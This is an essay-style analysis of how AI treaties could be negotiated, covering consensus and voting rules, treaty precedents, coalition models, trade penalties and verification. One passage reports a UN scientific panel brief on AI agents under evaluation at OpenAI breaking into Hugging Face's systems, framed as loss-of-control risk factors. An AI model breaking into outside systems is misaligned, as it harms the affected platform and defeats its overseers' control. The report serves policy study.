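The delay may have improved the treaty in other ways. *We have an Arms Trade Treaty! But the hard work starts now* (2013), a blog post published on the day of the vote, called the final text much stronger than the 2012 draft and thanked the United States for blocking that draft.

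Supporters of an AI agreement could use this route only if they had a finished text and enough votes. The CCW experts' report of September 2026 is not a draft treaty, so the Assembly would have to organise further negotiations before it had a text to adopt.

### Negotiating outside the UN

Governments that expect a veto can leave the forum before there is a text to block. In May 1996, the parties to the CCW tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Austria wrote the first draft.

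The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Only governments that had endorsed a declaration supporting a mine ban could take part fully, and the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States attended and asked for several changes, including an exception for mines in Korea. It withdrew its proposals when it could not win enough support. The conference adopted the treaty without a vote, and 122 states signed it in December.

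Norway used the same method for cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban. Governments again had to endorse a declaration before they could take full part in the final conference. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty, also without a vote, and 94 signed it that December.

The option of voting probably affected both conferences, even though nobody used it on the final text, because a delegation that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out. The declarations also prevented opponents of a ban from reopening the question of whether to have one during the negotiations.

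But powers that stayed out of the new forum still influenced the treaty. The United States did not attend the Dublin talks, yet several of its allies insisted on a clause that lets parties join military operations with countries outside the treaty. In AI talks, governments that buy American chips or depend on American models might ask for similar protection.

A separate process also needs a host that will pay for the meetings, provide a secretariat and persuade others to come. Canada and Norway had help from a large network of campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross, as well as evidence from hospitals and minefields. Supporters of a frontier AI treaty have less evidence of that kind and would have to agree on which systems to cover.

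### A General Assembly conference that can vote

Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban stayed within the UN but chose the voting rule from the start. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference to negotiate the treaty. The conference worked under the Assembly's rules, which let a two-thirds majority decide matters of substance.

After about four weeks of negotiations, the conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. No nuclear-armed state took part. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, had argued for changes but could not stop the text.

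Unlike the Oslo and Dublin conferences, this one was open to every UN member and required no declaration of support. Objectors could have attended and tried to weaken the treaty, but most stayed away, probably because they expected to lose the votes and did not want their presence to give the result more authority. Because the decision rule gave them no veto, they had less incentive to negotiate.

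A General Assembly conference on frontier AI could produce a treaty in the same way. Whether the treaty would do much good without the leading AI powers depends on its subject.

### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva shows what can happen when governments stay in a blocked forum. Its 65 members need consensus for everything, including the yearly programme of work that allows negotiations to start. The Conference has not produced a treaty since it completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992.

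In 1996 India blocked the Conference on Disarmament from adopting a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The Conference planned to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons next. Its members agreed in 2009 on a programme that included these negotiations, but Pakistan then prevented them from starting, arguing that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stocks. In 2013 the Assembly's president complained that the Conference had made no significant gains for more than a decade.

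The consensus rule cannot be the only cause, because members negotiated the chemical weapons treaty under the same rule. They agreed more about chemical weapons than about nuclear material, and some may have been content to let Pakistan take the blame. But the rule allowed Pakistan to stop negotiations on a treaty it could have declined to join.

The Conference also shows how hard it is to abandon a forum. It includes all the states with nuclear weapons, and leaving it would mean admitting that many years of diplomacy had failed. The parties to the CCW could face a similar problem if their new mandate produces little by 2028.

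### The vote on the UN's AI panel

An AI case from February 2026 shows that one objector can do little in a body that votes. The General Assembly had created its scientific panel on AI by consensus the previous August. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that, at the same August meeting, the United States called for a vote on an unrelated text and cast the only vote against it. The United States could also have called for a vote on the AI resolution, but it waited until the Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members.

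In that vote, on 12 February, the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay and the United States voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so the result is not a complete count of support for the panel.

The United States objected to the UN's reach into AI, and its representative, Lauren Lovelace, also said that Washington would not hand authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She criticised the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members, and said that the United States would work with like-minded countries instead.

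Secretary-General Guterres replied that the UN had selected the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three of its bodies. Two members are American and two are Chinese. These facts are a better answer to the fear that one government might control the panel than to the complaint about transparency, because the number of candidates does not show why the reviewers preferred one expert to another.

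The majority supported the panel for several reasons. Guterres said that it would let countries discuss AI as equals, whatever their technical capacity. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted those countries to have a fair part in AI governance. The European Union emphasised the panel's scientific independence. Britain wanted the panel's members to publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, according to the United Nations record. Mexico and the Group of 77 regretted that there had been a vote.

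If the Assembly had needed consensus, the United States could have stopped the appointments or demanded changes in return for accepting them. Ukraine, which objected to the Russian member, could have held up all 40. Instead, the panel was at work within months. Its co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, briefed the Assembly in June, when the European Union said it looked forward to their first report (EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026)).

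Governments that wanted to limit the panel could still appeal to the earlier consensus. At the June briefing, India said that the panel should keep to the mandate that states had agreed (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). A mandate adopted by vote would have been easier for the losing side to dismiss.

But the February vote is weak evidence of how governments would vote on a treaty. The panel cannot prescribe policy, so governments risked almost nothing by voting for its members. Some of the 117 would probably hesitate to back binding limits on AI if the United States threatened consequences.

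### Whether consensus is worth its cost

A consensus rule can bring powerful states into a negotiation that they would otherwise avoid. The United States joined the arms trade talks on the condition that they ran by consensus, and it eventually voted for the treaty, whereas the nuclear-armed states boycotted a conference where other states could outvote them. The participation of powerful states is especially valuable in AI talks because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

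Chatham House warns that the UN's consensus process could reduce AI agreements to the little that every country will accept. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies through a treaty, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models. If both judgements are right, a text that satisfied both countries would contain neither firm limits nor a reliable way to verify them. Chatham House still sees some value in such talks, because they signal a willingness to cooperate and can make later agreements easier.

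In principle, consensus also protects small states. In 2013 Nicaragua argued that adopting the arms trade treaty by vote created a risk of political abuse and wasted a chance for universal support. In practice the protection is uneven. Espinosa could overrule Bolivia, but no chair could have made the United States accept the biological weapons protocol in 2001.

As a group, small states often do better under majority voting, since they make up most of the UN's membership. They supplied many of the votes for the nuclear ban and the AI panel. But a small state with an unusual interest is safer with a veto, if other states respect that veto.

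Some defenders of consensus argue that a majority should not impose rules on sovereign states. This is a strong argument against letting a majority change the duties of existing parties without their consent. It is much weaker against a vote on the text of a new treaty, because a state that loses the vote can still refuse to join, even though it can no longer stop the others from going ahead.

Negotiators can also allow a vote as a last resort, as the draft rules for the plastics talks do. Under the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, three-quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment if efforts to reach consensus fail. This gives delegations time to accommodate an objector without guaranteeing the objector a veto.

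Governments seldom use such voting rules. In a database of environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47 percent of the decision rules in the treaties but 79 percent of those in actual use. Qualified majorities account for 22 percent on paper and 8 percent in practice. The threat of a vote may make holdouts settle, or governments may dislike voting so much that the threat is often empty. The figures are consistent with either explanation, but the plastics talks show that objectors take even an unused voting rule seriously enough to fight it.

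### Questions to settle before choosing a forum

Supporters of an agreement first need to know which governments it cannot work without. A limit on training the most capable models would achieve little if the United States and China both ignored it, so removing their formal veto would not make their participation less important. A smaller group of governments could agree on what developers must disclose before selling a model in their markets. A forum that lets willing governments proceed is more useful for that agreement than one that includes every major power.

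Supporters of a treaty also need to check what the forum may discuss. The UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue exclude military uses, while the CCW deals only with weapons. A treaty on frontier models that covered both civilian and military systems would need a new mandate, and objectors would probably fight hardest over that mandate. Supporters should therefore count votes for it as well as for the final text. A government that supports negotiations in general may still oppose moving them to another forum, as South Africa did with autonomous weapons.

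The rules should settle in advance what happens if consensus fails. Supporters can ask for a clause that provides for a vote after a fixed date, or for a report to the General Assembly, as in the arms trade talks. They are most likely to get it at the start, before governments know who will benefit. If a major power refuses to begin without a veto, the others can still set a date for deciding whether to continue elsewhere.

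A good voting rule can lose much of its value if the treaty has hard-to-meet requirements for entering into force. The nuclear test ban cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and India and several others have not. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring a set number of ratifications from any states. It would also need a way to update its technical standards, since a test that is useful for today's models may be useless for the next generation. Parties could let a two-thirds majority revise those standards and let governments that disagree opt out of the change.

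## What an agreement achieves when a leading AI power stays out

Willing governments can sometimes adopt an agreement over an objection, but it will bind only the states that join. If the United States or China stays out, its developers can carry on as before. The benefit to the states that join then depends on how much of the danger comes from their own developers and on how developers outside the agreement respond.

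### An example with five developers

Suppose five frontier developers each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent a year. A safety standard would cut the chance to 0.2 percent for any developer that follows it. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured such a risk.

| Situation | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
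|---|---|---|
| No standard | 9.6% | 64% |
| All five follow the standard | 1.0% | 10% |
| Three follow it, and the other two carry on as before | 4.5% | 37% |
| Three follow it, and the other two race ahead, which doubles their chance to 4% | 8.4% | 58% |
| Three follow it, and the other two copy part of it, which halves their chance to 1% | 2.6% | 23% |

If the two outsiders carry on as before, the agreement removes about half of the yearly risk. If they race ahead, it removes only about an eighth. If each outsider's yearly risk rises above roughly 4.6 percent, everyone would have been safer without the agreement.

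The outsiders might speed up to win customers from rivals that now spend months on testing. But they might also slow down a little, because those rivals are less likely to overtake them.

The assumption that the standard cuts risk tenfold is probably too optimistic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. If the standard only halves the risk from the three developers that follow it, the total risk is 6.8 percent a year if the outsiders carry on as before. If they race ahead, it is 10.6 percent, which is higher than with no agreement.

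The example also gives every developer the same risk, although the companies with the most computing power may build the most dangerous systems. The UN's scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). If the risk is 4 percent for each of the two outsiders and 0.7 percent for each of the other three developers, the total risk without an agreement is 9.8 percent, about the same as before. But an agreement that cuts the risk from those three tenfold lowers the total only to 8.0 percent.

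Developers may also fail for the same reason, such as a training method they all use. If a catastrophe could come only from a flaw that all five shared, a standard that covered only three of them might achieve nothing, because the other two would still cause it.

### Why self-enforcing agreements tend to be small or shallow

No court can reliably make a state keep its promises. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization explains that a state can break an agreement and then refuse to defend itself before the International Court of Justice. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett therefore asked which agreements would hold without outside enforcement. In his model, an agreement is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

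Suppose ten identical countries can each restrain their AI development. A country that does so loses 10, but every country, itself included, gains 4 from the added safety. No country would restrain itself alone, since it would lose more than it gained. Countries that join an agreement restrain themselves only if their combined gains exceed their combined losses.

With two members, each would pay 10 and gain 8, so neither would take part. With three, each pays 10 and gains 12. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop and the leaver would get nothing. But a fourth country already gains 12 for free. If it joined, it would gain 16 and pay 10, leaving it with 6, so it stays out. The agreement therefore stops at three members, who are each 2 better off, although each of the ten countries would be 30 better off if all of them took part.

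If each country instead values the extra safety at only 1.1, nine members would each lose a little, so the agreement works only with all ten. Every country joins because the agreement would collapse if any one stayed out, but each is only 1 better off. The model therefore predicts small agreements when there is much to gain and large ones when there is little. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 can be a "small" number for others.

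Governments can also attract members by demanding less of them. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) describes a choice between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones. In its model, where members cooperate only partially, a small coalition can grow large over time.

Economists disagree about how far to trust the finding that only small coalitions will sign an environmental agreement. In the basic model, at most three countries sign under realistic limits on emissions, according to *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*. Adding trade to the model can produce much larger coalitions, but without correspondingly large cuts in emissions. In *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, Karp and Simon (2012) argue that the consensus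 on small coalitions rests on particular worked examples.

The model's least realistic assumption for AI is that countries are identical. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about 90 percent of the computing power that the UN panel counted, while one among all the other countries would cover about 10 percent. Negotiators therefore learn little from the number of members unless they also know which countries have joined. The model also leaves out penalties on countries that stay out, which could make joining more attractive.

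### Minimum participation clauses and the test ban treaty

A minimum participation clause is one way to discourage free riding. Suppose the treaty in the first version of the ten-country example takes effect only if all ten ratify it. Each country then chooses between being 30 better off and getting nothing, so it no longer gains by staying out. But if one country refuses, the other nine would each still be 26 better off if they dropped the clause and went ahead. A country that expects them to do so may refuse anyway.

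Some treaties take effect only once enough countries have ratified and those countries account for a set share of the problem. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. It took effect within 16 months. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrial countries with 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the emissions requirement could not be met without Russia, so one hesitant government could decide whether the protocol took effect. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

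The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty lists 44 states that must ratify it before it can take effect, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Several nuclear powers wanted the list because a ban without India, Israel and Pakistan would have restricted their own testing and left those three free to test. India objected to its ratification being a condition and has never signed.

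The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed without ratifying. North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. More than 170 other states have ratified, but the treaty is still not in force.

The test ban has still had some effect. Its signatories set up a commission that built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. No other country is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion between 1998 and 2025. The treaty is probably only part of the reason, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by 1992. The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

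If an AI treaty requires ratification by both the United States and China, either can keep it from entering into force. A clause requiring ratification by countries with a set share of computing power could have a similar effect without naming anyone. If the panel's figures are right, all countries except the United States together have 25 percent, so any threshold above that gives the United States a veto. Requiring only a set number of ratifications avoids this, but the treaty might then enter into force without covering any leading developer.

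### Non-parties and the landmine and cluster munition treaties

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are the best test of whether a treaty can influence states that stay outside it. Governments negotiated both without the main military powers' support, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined either.

In his 2017 book *Norms Without the Great Powers*, the political scientist Adam Bower argues that the landmine treaty changed what governments expect of each other, even governments that never joined. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. Only about a dozen still do or keep the right to, and a few of those that stopped are not parties to the treaty. The United States has hardly used such mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 President Obama ruled out using them anywhere except the Korean peninsula.

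But much of the American change came before the treaty. Congress banned exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before governments signed the treaty. The policy has also been easy to reverse. President Trump lifted Obama's restrictions in 2020. President Biden restored them in 2022, then agreed in 2024 to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Russia has laid mines there on a large scale since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used them for as long as the treaty has existed.

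The evidence on cluster munitions is similar. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced that it would stop making them, partly because the political climate had made export approvals hard to get. This suggests that stigma can affect a company whose government has not accepted the ban. But in 2017 the American armed forces dropped a plan to give up their least reliable cluster munitions, and in 2023 the United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine.

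It is hard to know how much of the restraint came from the treaties. The campaigns that produced them also pressured governments and companies directly, and some armies had less use for mines once they had precision weapons. Non-parties' restraint seems to have lasted best where they gave up little by it. That restraint offered little protection once a non-party was fighting a major war.

Recently the pressure has worked in the other direction. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia and said they needed to be able to defend themselves against it. Ukraine, still a party to the landmine treaty, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

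These withdrawals support the view that members will not accept limits for long when a dangerous rival refuses them, though most of the five had stayed in the landmine treaty for over a decade with Russia outside, and they left only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The great majority of parties have remained. AI companies already compete intensely, so members of an AI agreement might be at a disadvantage from the start if a rival stays out.

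### Who endorsed the AI summit texts

Governments have little to lose by endorsing a voluntary declaration, yet the leading powers have refused several. The table lists the main texts from the AI summits and from the separate summits on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
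| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes |
| Military AI, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Military AI, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 countries | Yes | No |
| Military AI, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 countries | No | No |

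#### Paris and New Delhi

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned European governments against tightening rules on American companies. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. A weaker text might have satisfied the United States, but it would not have addressed Britain's complaint.

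A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". On security, it supports "industry-led voluntary measures" along with technical solutions and suitable policies. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the declaration has no accountability mechanisms.

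India delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures, according to an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). In the same report, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American endorsement as a sign that the companies had approved the agenda. During the summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Oman Observer). Brookings (2026) concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures.

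There is no proof that India weakened the summit declaration to win over the United States. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, is almost identical in wording to the final version, so the last-minute search for signatures changed almost nothing in the text. Any softening must have happened in earlier drafts.

The 2023 Bletchley declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and both the United States and China endorsed it, so they were once willing to sign a stronger statement about risk. Between that summit and the one in New Delhi, the American administration changed, but so did the purpose of the meetings. Time notes that the summits began as a way to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI, while Brookings describes a shift in New Delhi towards adoption and development. India and many other governments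 wanted that shift for their own reasons.

#### Military AI in A Coruña

Modest wording did not guarantee signatures at the summits on military AI. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 endorsing countries, including the nuclear-armed states Britain, France and Pakistan.

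The joint declaration on military AI sets out twenty principles, including human responsibility, testing and clear chains of command, but it is not legally binding. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. No change to the principles would have resolved that tension.

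*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by the Singapore research institute RSIS, finds that the text includes two of the five main recommendations made by the summits' own expert commission. It leaves out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS suggests that nuclear-armed states would not accept conditions on how they use their arsenals, and that other governments were wary of paying for new institutions. The organisers may have left these proposals out to attract support, but they still got fewer signatures than in 2023 or 2024.

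### The UN panel after the American vote

The UN's scientific panel on AI began work without American support, so its first months offer limited evidence of what an institution can do without it. The panel first met in March 2026 and produced its preliminary report in about three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). A fuller report is due in 2027 (The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*).

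On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), reports that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: an AI with a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable systems.

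The United States could not have stopped the brief, because the panel's findings need no approval from governments or the UN. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where Saudi Arabia fought over single phrases. Developing countries had wanted some link between governments and the AI panel, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. This independence may make the panel's conclusions easier for governments to ignore, because they have not agreed to them.

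The panel also kept ties to American industry despite the American vote. Four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. Some people see this as a threat to the panel's independence, but it also gives the panel members who know how developers work. One of its members, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, said on the day the brief came out that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

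A more serious limit is that the panel synthesises existing research, so it depends largely on what developers choose to publish. Its briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. An American administration that supported the panel might encourage companies to share more with it, but they could still decline.

It is harder to tell whether the panel has influenced any government. On the day of the brief, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control and indicated that the world needs an independent supervisory body. Guterres welcomed the declaration and urged experts at frontier developers to engage with the panel (dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*). Finland and Norway had presumably planned the declaration before they saw the brief, so the brief probably did not cause it. There is no sign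 that the panel has changed American policy.

### Whether to go ahead without a leading power

Critics of partial agreements argue that rules are ineffective if they don't cover the leading developers. Many proposed AI treaties would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. If neither the United States nor China joined, a treaty with even the lowest threshold would miss most frontier models, because companies in those two countries develop nearly all of them.

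Such rules could also do harm. Developers that follow them may lose staff and investment to those that don't, so the least careful companies end up building the most capable systems. Voters may wrongly believe that governments have dealt with the problem. And if members later leave because a rival has pulled ahead, their departure may discredit the idea of a treaty for years.

Supporters reply that a standard can influence developers it does not bind. Customers, investors and courts can ask a company why it does less than its competitors, much as campaigners did with makers of cluster munitions. A rule on models sold in member countries would also apply to foreign companies that want to sell there. In the five-developer example, the yearly risk falls from 4.5 to 2.6 percent if the outsiders adopt part of the standard.

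They also argue that institutions take years to build, so they are worth starting early. The test ban's monitoring network was useful long before the treaty could enter into force. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July that agreement among the UN's 193 members is "almost impossible" and that governments could never build the organisation today (Stokel-Walker). This is a reason to look after existing bodies, but also to doubt that governments can create many more.

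A state that stays out can join later if the agreement survives. China and France stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than twenty years before joining in 1992, though France had said from the start that it would act as if it were a party. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. The UN panel's members serve until February 2029 (United Nations), three weeks after the next American president takes office, so a new administration could work with the panel without having to negotiate its creation.

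Both sides have a good case, but they are often talking about different kinds of agreement. Incident reporting, shared testing methods and scientific assessment place little burden on members, so a state gains little advantage by refusing them. These are worth adopting even if both leading powers stay out. Strict limits on development are much riskier to adopt without those powers, because they slow members down and may benefit whoever ignores them. Governments could put both in one treaty, with the lighter duties taking effect after a set number of ratifications and the limits on development only after the states with most of the computing power have joined. The United States could then delay the limits by staying out, but it could not prevent other states from building the means to monitor compliance with them.

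## Changing what the objector gains by refusing

Supporters of an agreement can try to win over an objector by offering it benefits for joining or threatening it with losses for refusing. How much they have to offer or threaten depends on whether the objector can still block the agreement.

The blocker described earlier gets 1 a year from joining, 2 from staying out of a deal that others make, and 4 if there is no deal. While it can block, it compares 1 with 4, so the others must offer it a benefit worth more than 3. A penalty for staying out doesn't help, because there is no agreement yet to stay out of. Once the others can go ahead without it, refusing gets the blocker only 2, so a benefit worth more than 1 is enough, as is a penalty of that size or a mix of the two.

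Supporters should therefore settle the decision rule before they bargain over benefits. If they make their offer while consensus is still required, they may have to offer three times as much to get the blocker to sign. The calculation assumes that the blocker cannot punish the others for going ahead without it, though a powerful state often can.

### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The Montreal Protocol limits ozone-depleting chemicals such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. China and India stayed out at first. They expected to make many more refrigerators, and they argued that richer countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for the costlier substitutes.

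In London in 1990, the parties agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. The budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. They also wrote into the treaty that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on receiving the money and technology. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer countries have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund.

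This payment gave other countries little reason to hold out, because any developing country that joined could claim its costs under the same rules. The fund also paid for specific projects, such as converting a factory, so a government could not easily take the money and do nothing. But checking was imperfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the fund had paid to end production. Emissions fell after the discovery.

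An AI agreement could offer computing power, training or access to models. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and this kind of benefit-sharing the most promising incentives for joining. Benefit-sharing would suit the many governments that, before the Global Dialogue, put capacity-building first. It might also suit a leading power that wants more customers for its companies, but it offers little to a government whose main aim is to keep its lead.

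### Trade limits on non-parties

The Montreal Protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. Its parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Later, they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties and importing products that contained them from non-parties. An outsider would lose suppliers and customers as more of its trading partners joined. Researchers often cite South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods, as a country that joined to avoid these losses.

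Every UN member eventually joined. The trade limits were only part of the reason, since the fund was also attractive and companies had begun to sell substitutes. American officials had calculated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to the United States even if it acted alone. But the threat to restrict trade was believable because members had little to lose by carrying it out. They were already giving up the chemicals, and their makers of substitutes gained from the restrictions.

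Robert Trager and others have proposed something similar for AI, as Scholefield and colleagues explain. An international organisation would certify states that enforce safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both took part, other states would have a strong reason to join. Without those two, members would cut themselves off from most of the best models, so the restriction could hurt them more than it hurt outsiders.

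### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader trade penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would each charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution the goods had caused.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions, with tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 percent tariff left many regions outside.

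This is because a higher carbon price makes membership more expensive but does not increase what the tariff costs outsiders. Suppose a tariff would cost an outsider $1 billion a year. The outsider will join if membership costs $500 million, but not if it costs $3 billion. A moderate AI tariff might likewise persuade a government to accept incident reporting, but probably not to halt development of its best models.

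The model leaves out retaliation. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid outsiders from responding with their own, but governments have not done so. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, set up a "Climate Club" in 2022 that does not penalise non-members.

### Laboratory tests of linkage

In *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'* (2002), Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck tested whether people contribute more to a common pool when doing so affects their other dealings. Groups of students alternated between two games. In one, they could contribute to the pool. In the other, they could give money to another player after seeing how that player had behaved. Contributions stayed high as long as players expected to need each other's help. When they expected only more rounds of the pool game, contributions soon collapsed.

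Retaliation can undo this effect. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let players pay to reduce a free rider's earnings, then let the free rider strike back. Punished players retaliated about a quarter of the time. Cooperative players became less willing to punish, and the groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

These games support linking trade to cooperation only where outsiders cannot easily retaliate. The players also have equal resources, whereas in AI one or two governments control much of what the others would want to trade for.

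### Verification

Better verification can win over a government that refuses only because it fears cheating. Suppose such a government gains 3 if its rival complies and loses 6 if the rival cheats unnoticed for years. It should join only if it thinks compliance is more than two-thirds likely. If inspectors would expose cheating within months and reduce the loss to 1, the government should join even if it puts the chance of compliance at 30 percent. But better verification won't win over a government that would dislike the agreement even if everyone complied.

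The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows what verification can achieve. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The United States had at first demanded inspections almost anywhere at short notice, but it backed away from this demand when the Soviet Union seemed ready to agree, because American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in sensitive American sites. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty ended in 2019.

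For AI, Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally devices built into chips. Those devices could reveal more about how a developer uses its chips, but governments might have to replace or modify hardware already in use. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out the inspections so that rivals would be less suspicious of each other.

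### Duties that depend on a condition

A government can also accept a duty that begins only when its rivals accept the same one. It then risks little by signing first. In the climate talks before 2010, for example, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20 percent by 2020, and by 30 percent if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It never adopted the higher target, because it did not consider the others' efforts comparable. Such an offer needs a condition that nobody can dispute, and any named rival can still keep the duty from starting by refusing it.

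The main duty in the "conditional AI safety treaty" that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 depends on a finding of danger rather than on what rivals accept. Public AI safety institutes would have access to the inner workings of models above a computation threshold and would test them during development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make sure that development paused.

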